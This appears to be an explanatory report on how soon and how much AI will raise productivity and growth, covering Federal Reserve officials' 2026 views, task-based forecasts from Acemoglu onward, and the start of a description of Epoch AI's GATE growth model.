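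There are good reasons to expect AI to raise productivity sooner than electricity and computers did. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread across 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones much sooner. However, Comin and Hobijn measured when a technology arrived in a country, not when it raised productivity there. ChatGPT reached most countries almost at once, but the process that leads from arrival to higher productivity is still to come.

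A firm also doesn't have to tear down its factory to use AI, so it avoids the main obstacle in David's account. Zhao adds that the cost of using AI is falling faster than the price of personal computers did, and that a firm can benefit even if its customers and suppliers don't use AI, which was not true of email. Still, old databases and job descriptions can hold a firm back much as old shafts and belts did.

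AI may speed up its own adoption. About two thirds of the $1.70 that accompanied each dollar of computer hardware went into software and databases, and writing software is one of AI's strongest skills. If AI halved that part of the cost, the $1.70 would fall to about $1.13. Earlier general-purpose technologies could not do this kind of work for the firms adopting them.

The other third, reorganizing people's work, may be harder to speed up. Lichtenberg reports that 29% of the 2,400 knowledge workers in an April 2026 survey admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. One of the survey's sponsors sells AI to businesses, so there is reason for some skepticism about the figure, but workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to resist.

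Stephen Messer, who runs an AI company, expects AI to show up in the productivity data after five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. Counting from ChatGPT's release, that means between 2027 and 2030. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) writes that companies in his firm's network fix failed AI projects within weeks. But these companies already work with an AI supplier and probably reorganize faster than most.

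## What do officials and experts mean by "still early"?

People who call AI "still early" may mean that few people or firms use it, that its users do little of their work with it, that its effects don't yet appear in economic statistics, that its abilities are far from their limit, or that investors haven't yet earned a return.

Officials, researchers and executives took each of these positions in 2026. On February 17, Barr said generative AI was in the very early stages of its spread. In August, Baslandze and colleagues described its use in US firms as shallow and found that measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. On November 16, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside", according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).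 Two weeks later, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Such limits make sense only if AI's abilities can still grow a great deal.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet would together invest more than $800 billion in 2026. That would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, which means much of the return has to come later.

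Most claims that AI development is "still early" combine an observation that little has happened so far, which data can confirm, with a forecast that much more will happen, usually with no date given.

"Too early to tell" is a more modest claim because it concerns only the evidence. Gulf Times reported that Fed officials agreed AI would be transformative but thought it was too early to tell how or when its effects would be felt.

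### The Fed staff's assessment

The fullest official assessment is the staff paper by Carollo and colleagues, which the Fed published on November 12, 2026. It represents its authors' views, not those of the Fed's Board of Governors. Most of the analysis was finished in June, so some figures are already out of date.

They find the clearest effects in investment. JRJ (2026), a Chinese financial news site, gives the main figures in its summary of the paper. Companies' plans for new data centers totaled more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In the paper's middle scenario, data center investment reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, or over 2% of GDP. About half of the money goes to imports, mainly computing equipment, which add nothing to US output. Shortages could also slow construction. Some of the gas turbines needed to power the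 data centers now take more than five years to arrive, up from two.

The paper also cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that spending by cloud computing companies will rise 75%, from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027, and then 7%, to $1.77 trillion, in 2028. If the bank is right, the investment boom will be close to leveling off in 2028, perhaps before AI has had much effect on productivity.

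Carollo and colleagues describe the same adoption pattern as the surveys, with many workers using AI for their jobs but few using it every day. Firms tend to use it in a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance. Its use is still relatively low in research and development, where it could raise growth for the longest time.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. One study in the paper found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than laying many off. A New York Fed survey found that firms more often retrained than dismissed workers whose jobs AI might affect. The most affected occupations make up a small part of total employment, so even a large change in them would hardly affect the national unemployment rate.

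Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has contributed little to productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, because AI appears to be a general-purpose technology.

Their evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that little has changed so far than for the claim that most of the transition lies ahead. They put AI's future effects outside the scope of the paper and don't estimate how large the rest of the transition will be or when it will happen. A reader who doubts that AI resembles electricity could accept every figure in the paper and still reject the view that most of the transition is yet to come.

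### Warsh's three scenarios

Warsh gave his remarks in San Francisco, at a conference of a Fed task force on productivity and jobs. He described three ways AI could affect the economy:

- **Broad gains.** AI raises productivity, and both workers and owners of capital benefit. Growth stays above its long-run average and the economy stays close to full employment.
- **Disruption.** Growth is also above average, but automation displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs, and unemployment rises.
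- **Disappointment.** Returns on AI investment fall short, share prices drop, and the economy slows. It eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains.

Inquisitr quotes Warsh as calling these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". He gave no probabilities or dates, so later events can't prove them wrong. They are also hard to tell apart now, because heavy investment, high share prices and small productivity gains could precede any of them. Fed staff have begun to explore such possibilities with economic models, and *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that their planning includes attacks on critical infrastructure.

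Warsh's case for optimism is that AI could speed up the search for new ideas. If it does so broadly, he said, growth could stay well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). This faster growth, as opposed to a one-time gain, depends on the kind of use that Carollo and colleagues found to be relatively uncommon in firms, though much of the research that leads to new ideas takes place in universities and AI companies.

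A week earlier, the economist Jason Furman published estimates that suggest how bad the disappointing scenario might be. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he used the Fed's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one that had no data center boom. He estimated that construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

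A collapse of both would roughly reverse these effects, but faster. The downturn would be mild by historical standards, though Furman warns that his figures come from a single model. Heavy losses among lenders could make the damage greater, and Van Nieuwerburgh finds that AI companies increasingly rely on debt and complicated leasing arrangements that make their obligations harder to see.

### Reports of gains from executives

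Several executives at the conference said that the gains had already begun. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) reports that Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80%. The two figures are equivalent, because an engineer who builds five features in the time one used to take cuts the labor cost of each by 80%. Levchin has an interest in telling investors that his company's costs are falling.

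Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, said that twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. Stripe earns money from these businesses, and some may have chosen it over a competitor. Even if the number of startups is rising this fast, most will be too small to affect national productivity for several years.

Erik Wexler, chief executive of the nonprofit health system Providence, said software that transcribes appointments saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. That is far more than the average worker reports saving with AI. But if doctors go home earlier instead of seeing more patients, official productivity figures may miss much of the benefit.

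None of these accounts contradicts the Fed staff. A few firms can gain a great deal while the average firm gains almost nothing, and the successful ones are more likely to speak at a conference on AI.

The leaders of the task force also have a stake in AI. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists them as Marc Andreessen, Charles I. Jones and Asha Sharma. Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies, Jones is a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, and Sharma is an executive at Microsoft. Jones attended the conference but did not speak, because Anthropic was about to go public. Warsh has asked the task force to recommend improvements to Fed policymaking by the end of the year.

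### What holds AI back?

Despite his investments, Andreessen predicted that AI's economic effects would disappoint both utopians and doomers. He divides the economy into industries that can change quickly, such as technology and media, and industries where regulation and weak competition prevent change, such as health care, education and housing. If AI transforms only the first group, it will destroy fewer jobs but also add less to growth. As a startup investor, Andreessen would benefit from looser regulation, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

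Economists told Warsh that firms, not the technology, set the pace of AI adoption, and that AI use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for this view in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published on November 10, 2026. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If so, rapid progress in mathematics and coding is a poor guide to how soon AI will change ordinary jobs.

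Their argument would be weaker if AI could carry out much of the reorganization itself, or run new companies that have no old habits to change. Executives said at the conference that startups are more willing than established firms to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own. If such startups grow quickly and take customers from older firms, the economy could change faster than most existing firms do.

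If regulation is the main cause of delay, productivity should soon rise in software and media but hardly at all in health care. If the main cause is the need to reorganize work, gains should be slow in all three, and largest in firms that redesign their work. Wexler's example is some evidence against Andreessen's explanation, because hospitals are heavily regulated and still found a use for AI that saves time. But transcription requires little change in how a hospital works, so the example isn't evidence against the explanation given by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

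### Why the stage matters to a central bank

A central bank raises interest rates when spending exceeds what the economy can produce. Building data centers adds to spending now, while higher productivity would add to production later, so AI can push inflation up at first and down afterward. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly on AI and the Economy*, Daly said, "this is all about the timing."

The first effect is already visible. According to JRJ, Carollo and colleagues found that consumer prices for a group of products including computers and video equipment rose by almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years. Software prices rose too, possibly because companies charged for new AI features. The effect on overall inflation has been noticeable but limited. In August, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) said that AI could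 lower inflation but that such a fall was "not yet evident".

In his May 28 speech, Musalem explained why even a genuine productivity boom might not justify lower interest rates. If the boom is temporary, it mainly reduces companies' costs, which lowers inflation. If people expect it to last, households borrow against their higher future incomes and firms invest more. Both raise the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. In the simplest textbook model, one extra percentage point of expected long-run growth raises the natural rate by about one point.

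The difference between a level effect and a growth effect therefore matters for policy today. A one-time gain in productivity could allow the Fed to cut rates, while a lasting rise in growth could require it to raise them.

Musalem's third case, which he thinks is closest to the present, is a boom that people expect but that has not begun. Investors bid up shares and companies build data centers, so spending rises before production does. He would keep interest rates high enough to restrain inflation and lower them if the gains arrive. If the Fed cut rates in anticipation and the gains never came, inflation would stay high and people might stop believing that the Fed would control it. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, took a similar position the same day. In remarks reported by Reuters, he warned that the more people expect from AI, the higher rates may have to go to keep the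 economy from overheating.

History supports some caution. In the 1970s, Fed officials overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold. In the 1990s, Chairman Alan Greenspan correctly recognized a productivity boom and didn't raise rates when the economy seemed to be growing too fast, but he didn't cut them either. Musalem points out that the Fed kept its rate above 5% while underlying inflation fell from about 3% toward 2%, so the 1990s are a better precedent for patience than for low rates.

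Other Fed officials drew different lessons from the promise of AI:

| Official | Date in 2026 | View of AI and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Barr, governor | February 17 | How deeply firms use AI is unclear; hold rates steady for some time |
| Lisa Cook, governor | February 24 | Monetary policy can do little about job disruption from AI |
| Alberto Musalem, St. Louis Fed | May 28 | Don't rely on future productivity to reduce inflation now |
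| Philip Jefferson, vice chair | November 13 | AI may raise capacity "substantially but gradually"; lasting gains could mean higher rates |
| Kevin Warsh, chairman | November 16 | AI could sustain faster growth, but the risks are serious |

PYMNTS's *Fed's Cook Says AI Productivity Boom May Call for Broader Policy Toolkit* reports a point by Cook that is relevant to Warsh's scenario of disruption. Lower interest rates encourage companies to hire, but they don't train a displaced clerk for a new occupation.

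Warsh and Jefferson differ mainly in emphasis. Warsh has previously argued that AI could let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which would allow lower interest rates. He didn't mention inflation at the conference. Jefferson said demand from AI investment was already adding to price pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). In October the Fed held its main rate at 3.75 to 4%, and many of its policymakers have since signaled support for raising it.

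### What would show that AI is no longer early?

A claim that effects are "not yet visible" can stay true for years if nobody sets a deadline. According to investingLive, the governor of the Bank of Canada said in September 2024 that there was little evidence that AI was displacing enough workers to reduce total employment. Fed staff could say much the same in November 2026.

The claim also depends on what statisticians measure. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes that the US national accounts have no line for AI, so economists must infer its effects from other figures. St. Louis Fed staff use a model in which productivity growth switches between high and low periods. They put the probability that the economy was in a high period in early 2026 at 25%, and even a much higher probability would not show that AI had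 caused the faster growth.

The table below lists possible tests for four of the claims. One column lists what would be evidence that the early stage is over, and the other lists what would be evidence that the expected change isn't coming. The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents people from postponing the deadline.

| Claim | The early stage is over if | The forecast looks wrong if |
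|---|---|---|
| Few firms use AI | More than half do in the Census Bureau's survey | The share is still below 30% at the end of 2028 |
| Use is shallow | Workers use AI in a quarter of their work hours | The share is still below 8% at the end of 2030 |
| Effects aren't in the statistics | Productivity growth stays high for several years, led by industries that use AI most | Those industries show no extra gains by 2034 |
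| Returns are still to come | Profits from AI cover the full cost of the investment | Companies write off much of the investment by 2032 |

Already, 62% of adults use AI, so the claim that few people use it is false. The Census Bureau's figure for firms would reach 50% in late 2029 if it kept rising at its recent pace.

The date for deep use is much less certain. Generative AI's share of work hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about a year and a half. It will reach a quarter of work hours around 2039 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, or around 2031 if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

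The 2034 deadline for productivity gains makes sense only if AI follows the same schedule as computers, whose gains peaked twelve years after the investment. Someone who expects a boom could reasonably ask for more time, because firms are still increasing their spending on AI. But if every new investment extends the deadline, no evidence could show that the boom isn't coming.

Investment returns are an especially high bar for AI to meet, and rising revenue alone wouldn't be enough. Van Nieuwerburgh projects about $10.3 trillion of US investment in AI data centers from 2025 through 2032. To earn 10% a year on that sum, investors would need profits of about $1 trillion a year after paying to replace outdated chips.

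Evidence could contradict the claim that AI's abilities are far from their limit much sooner. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, or more than three times a year. If the best models at the end of 2027 could not complete longer tasks than the best models of late 2026, the trend would clearly have broken. Even then, a new training method could restart growth, as training models to reason did in 2024.

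## How does a forecast get from tasks to GDP?

Most mainstream forecasts of AI's economic effects start with individual tasks, such as answering a customer's question or drafting a report. Economists estimate what share of the economy's tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each, then multiply the two. They rely on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

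Each task counts in proportion to its share of GDP. If tasks that make up 5% of GDP become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources. It can use the freed resources to make something else, so TFP rises by about 1%. The theorem is exact only for very small changes.

The last step is from TFP to GDP. Higher TFP makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it and output rises further. One of the assumptions Cunningham collected from published forecasts is that a 1% gain in TFP raises output per hour by about 1.5%. GDP rises by the same percentage if people work as many hours as before.

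### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated the best-known forecast of this kind in the spring of 2024 and published it in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). In a commentary for Project Syndicate, he wrote that nobody can say with any confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. But he argued that most of its effects over the next ten years must come from existing technologies and improvements to them, so existing studies can provide the inputs. He multiplied four numbers:

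19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

Multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI by the share of those that firms will find profitable to automate within ten years shows that AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks. Multiplying the labor saving on each affected task by labor's share of the cost shows that these tasks become about 15% cheaper. The product of these two results is a 0.7% increase in total factor productivity (TFP) after ten years, which is only 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year.

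Aghion and Bunel (2024) explain in *AI and Growth* where the inputs come from. The 19.9% is from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated which tasks language models could make significantly faster. The 23% is from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision (the use of AI to interpret images) rather than language models. They found that at current costs, US firms would gain from using AI for only that share of the vision tasks it could do.

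The 27% is the average of two results published in 2023, a 14% gain for customer service workers and a 40% gain for people doing professional writing. The 57% is labor's share of the value produced, adjusted for the kinds of work exposed to AI.

Except for the labor share, these inputs describe AI in 2023 or earlier, when leading models had time horizons of minutes instead of days.

Acemoglu thought that even 0.7% might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Some future uses will involve harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and success can't be measured objectively. Allowing for this, he put the gain at less than 0.55%, according to the draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The blogger considered a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, but warned readers not to confuse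 that with the draft's exact figure, which was 0.71% over ten years.

### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Two months after Acemoglu's draft, Aghion and Bunel used his formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost exactly the figure the blogger found plausible. They kept his labor share and changed the other three inputs. The table below shows the result of changing those inputs one at a time, with earlier changes kept in place.

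| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 4.6% |
| Labor saving | 27% | 40% | 6.8% |

The largest change has the weakest support. The 60% comes from a 2023 study in which Pizzinelli and colleagues looked at the abilities jobs require, not at their tasks. A job can depend on abilities that AI has and still include many tasks that AI can't do. Aghion and Bunel also cite a study of tasks in rich countries that found 18.5% exposed, close to Acemoglu's figure.

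Aghion and Bunel have a better case for raising the profitable share. Svanberg and colleagues calculated their 23% at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel used an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year. At that rate, the profitable share reaches about 50% after ten years in Svanberg and colleagues' projections.

Even this may be too cautious. At 22% a year, the cost of computing falls about 12-fold in a decade, while Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold in a single year. But the cost of fitting AI into firms' own systems may fall much more slowly.

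Aghion and Bunel estimated a 40% labor saving by adding a third study, in which programmers were 55.8% more productive with AI. Acemoglu had left that study out because the task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel also used a gain of about 25% instead of 14% for customer service, because the gain reached that level after a few months of use.

If a forecaster accepts Aghion and Bunel's higher figures for profitability and labor savings but keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% for exposure, the gain is 2.3% over ten years. That is three times Acemoglu's estimate and a third of theirs. Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on which studies they take the inputs from, so Acemoglu's result is at the bottom of their range.

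The newest prominent forecast of this kind is the set of three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator last updated in November 2026, lists their inputs:

| Scenario | Tasks affected | Share of cases in which AI is used | Productivity gain in each case | TFP gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% |
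| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | 13.4% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI does. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports this share as 4%, 12% and nearly a third in the three scenarios. The modest scenario nearly matches Acemoglu's forecast but takes six years instead of ten. In all three scenarios, the GDP gain is more than twice the TFP gain, presumably because firms invest much more.

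Anthropic's Economic Index used data on Claude conversations as inputs to the same framework and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares this estimate with Acemoglu's. But people bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the savings in those conversations may be larger than AI would produce on other work.

### The 20% estimate

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives a much higher figure. In its experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked alone, and others could use one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if expert graders rated it highly.

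People with AI earned 81% more per minute, excluding bonuses, mainly because they finished sooner. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%.

Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade. By then, people with AI would produce 175% more per hour than people without it. He then put this figure into Acemoglu's formula:

19.9% × 175% × 57% ≈ 20%

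The formula has only three numbers because Merali left out the 23%, the share of exposed tasks for which using AI would be profitable. He argued that it would be profitable for all of them, because running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. Restoring the 23% gives a gain of about 4.6%, and using Aghion and Bunel's 50% instead gives about 10%.

Merali is probably right that 23% is too low, but replacing it with 100% assumes that every firm will use AI for every exposed task. Firms that could profit from AI often don't use it yet, and his experiment doesn't show how quickly they will start, because he gave people the models and had them practice first.

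The 175% also measures extra output per hour, while the formula calls for a cost saving, which can never exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour spends 64% less time on each task. With 64% in the formula, the gain is 7.2% without the profitability factor and 1.7% with it. Extra output and time saved are nearly equal when gains are small, but here the difference between them accounts for well over half of the estimate.

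The estimate could be too low. Participants used a basic chatbot with few tools, and the formula leaves out any effect of AI on research. Merali also used the productivity gain from the fifth year, although the gain would exceed 300% by the tenth. That tenth-year gain is equivalent to a 76% time saving, and using it would raise the estimate only from 7.2% to 8.6%.

Other results from the experiment are less encouraging for the forecast. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI produced no statistically significant gain in earnings. On analytical and writing tasks, people's average grade stayed at about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they used, although the best models scored above 6 working alone. Firms might therefore gain more by letting AI do some tasks by itself, a possibility that Merali's projection of faster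 human workers doesn't include.

### What other forecasters add

Acemoglu's formula treats the economy as one list of tasks. According to Cunningham, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief divided the economy into sectors in a 2024 study and added two effects. The first is that sectors buy from each other, so if AI makes legal and accounting services cheaper, a carmaker that uses them can make cars at a lower cost.

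The second effect reduces the gain. When one sector becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and it may shrink as a share of GDP while slower sectors grow. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease, after William Baumol.

Suppose half of an economy's workers write software and the other half cut hair, and people always want the same mix of the two. If programmers become twice as productive, some of them can become hairdressers, and total output rises by 33%. A second doubling adds 20% and a third only 11%, because by then few people still work in software. Output can never more than double, however productive programmers become, because even if everyone cut hair there would be only twice as many haircuts as at the start.

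With both effects, the OECD economists estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. A later version of their study raised this to between 0.3 and 0.9, the range that Barr cited in February 2026. In their comparison of the G7 countries, the United States and the United Kingdom gain the most, partly because they have large finance and technology industries, while some of the others gain up to 50% less.

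In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, added gradual adoption. It counted a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its tasks, which was true of 42% of jobs. It then applied the same 23% as Acemoglu, leaving about 10% of GDP, and assumed that labor savings would grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

If firms made all of these changes at once, a 25% saving on 10% of GDP would be worth about 2.5% of GDP. Because adoption takes time, Penn Wharton expects AI to raise the level of productivity and GDP by only 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. It expects AI's contribution to annual growth to peak at about 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then decline each year.

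Goldman Sachs's forecast of March 2023 is much higher. Its economists went through more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could do 13 of 39 types of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. They left out jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. They assumed AI would probably replace workers if it could do at least half of their job, and would help them if it could do between 10% and 49%. By this method, AI would replace 7% of US workers, help 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

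Goldman concluded that AI could raise US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year over the ten years following widespread adoption, which it associated with about half of businesses using AI. Its forecast was therefore conditional on adoption, whereas Acemoglu and Penn Wharton had to estimate how much AI firms would use by a given date.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for Congress, includes a small effect from AI in its main forecast. In its February 2026 outlook, it expects productivity to grow faster as more people and firms adopt generative AI (CBO 2026). AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts this boost at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036.

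The table below compares these forecasts. The TFP figure for Goldman is the bank's 1.5 points of labor productivity growth divided by 1.5, the multiplier mentioned earlier. The yearly figures are a tenth of the ten-year ones.

| Forecast | What it adds or assumes | Extra TFP growth, points a year | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI affects 4.6% of tasks | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| CBO | Small boost within a forecast of the whole economy | 0.1 | 1% |
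| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Gradual adoption | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| OECD, 2024 | Links between sectors, growth of slow sectors | 0.25–0.6 | 2.5–6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | Higher exposure, cheaper AI | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Widespread adoption has already happened | About 1 | About 10% |
| Merali | Steadily better models, used for all exposed tasks | About 2 | 20% |

The boost CBO expects from AI is tiny compared with the uncertainty in its growth forecast. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average GDP growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. For 2026 alone, it gives a two-thirds chance of growth between 0.5% and 3.9%. An error of 0.1 points in the AI estimate would be too small to detect within that range, which is one reason such forecasts are difficult to score.

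CBO doesn't rule out larger effects. CBO (2026) explained in January that it tries to put its projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. It finished this forecast on December 3, 2025, before any 2026 AI models came out. The White House is far more optimistic about the economy as a whole and expects growth of 3.0% a year.

In July 2026, former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf and two other economists modeled the federal budget under four AI scenarios, ranging from broad productivity gains to major, permanent job losses, The Center Square reported. A single middle estimate can't show Congress how much the budget would differ between them.

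### Forecasts with the same inputs

Several forecasts are similar partly because they use the same studies. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and a 2025 IMF study of Europe all rely on the 23% from computer vision. The IMF study also takes its 19.9% and 27% from Acemoglu, and it expects a gain of about 1% over five years. If 23% is too low, all three forecasts are too low.

High forecasts can also depend on one another. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, published a model in 2024 in which AI makes GDP almost 30% higher after ten years. They assumed that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, partly on the basis of Goldman's forecast, rather than estimating the effect themselves.

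Some of the inputs already look out of date. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6% of tasks after ten years, but according to the St. Louis Fed, US workers were already using generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours by the second quarter of 2026. His inputs also imply that AI will save 1.2% of the economy's labor after ten years, while workers say it already saves them 2.2% of their hours. Multiplying that 2.2% by his labor share would give a TFP gain of about 1.3% in less than four years, almost twice what he forecast for ten.

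This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Acemoglu's 4.6% is too low for a ten-year forecast. An hour spent with AI is not the same as a task that AI has made cheaper, and the time savings are workers' own guesses.

Adoption has also been faster than Penn Wharton assumed. It expected 40 to 50% of workers to be using generative AI by the end of the first decade, but in May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 45% already were.

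### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures savings on work that people already do. It includes the value of answering customers' questions more cheaply, but not the value of a product that nobody could make before. Penn Wharton warns that its projections omit new products and quality improvements. Most of these forecasts also leave out faster research, which could raise growth for much longer.

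Including some of the omitted factors would lower the estimates. Acemoglu points out that AI can create new tasks with negative social value, so a rise in GDP may overstate the benefit to the public. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep new competitors out. They think something similar happened after the digital boom of the 1990s, when companies such as Google and Amazon grew large enough to discourage new rivals.

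The formula also becomes unreliable when costs fall a lot. Suppose some tasks account for 5% of GDP and AI makes them 90% cheaper. The formula gives a gain of 4.5%. If people keep consuming the output of these tasks in the same proportion to everything else, the true gain is about 4.7%, close to the formula's estimate. But if they keep spending the same share of their income on these tasks, they get about ten times as much output from them, and the gain is about 12%. The error is small for modest savings such as Acemoglu's 15%, but it could be large for a technology that can do a week of someone's work for a few dollars.

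### The case for low estimates

Economists who defend the low estimates can accept that AI is improving quickly and still argue that slow adoption and difficult tasks will keep its effects small for the next ten years. So far, the national evidence collected by Carollo and colleagues supports their argument.

However, slow adoption is a better reason to expect the gains to be late than to expect them to be small. If firms take twenty years to use AI fully, Acemoglu's ten-year figure could be correct even if the eventual gain is many times larger. The IMF economists limited their forecast to five years because the method doesn't capture how AI might transform the economy in the longer run.

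The argument about difficult tasks also applies to the eventual size of AI's effect on GDP. Acemoglu defines hard tasks as those with no objective measure of success, much like the open-ended work on which Epoch AI found that leading models still fall short. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 are weak evidence against him on this point because a computer could check them, so they count as easy-to-learn tasks by his definition.

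Merali's experiment also fits this view, since AI helped much less with tasks that took several steps in other software. But the participants had models from 2025 or earlier, without the tools that AI agents now use to carry out these steps on their own. Another experiment could test whether a similar gap remains with the agents of 2026, and its result would be a better input for the next forecast than a 2023 study of customer service.

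## Why do growth models disagree so widely?

In the task-based forecasts, AI adds at most about 2 percentage points a year to growth. Output grows by 20 or 30% a year in some models of the whole economy. Cunningham compiled 14 estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025, and the selection below shows their range.

| Estimate | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 |
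| IMF, for Europe, 2025 | 0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity (TFP), Goldman's is for labor productivity, and the two highest are closer to total growth in output. But using the same measure for all 14 estimates would still leave a wide gap between the 12 that are below 3 points and the other two, which are 18 and 30.

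Cunningham observes that most economists treat AI as a one-time shock. They estimate only what AI with roughly its present abilities will do for the economy once it has spread. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* likewise finds that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to agree.

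AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the dispute to three questions: which work AI can automate, how much institutions will slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. The models' results depend just as much on a fourth question, how far people can replace scarce goods with abundant ones.

### GATE

Epoch AI released its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model in March 2025 and described it in *GATE* (2025). The model is a loop with four steps:

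1. **Investment buys computing power.** Money goes into AI chips and into research that improves chips and software. The model multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the software to get "effective compute", so software that is twice as efficient counts the same as twice as many chips. Expanding the supply of chips quickly is very expensive.
2. **Computing power automates tasks.** Some of it goes to training. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in training lets AI do the same additional share of the economy's tasks, until it can do all of them. The rest of the computing power runs AI workers.
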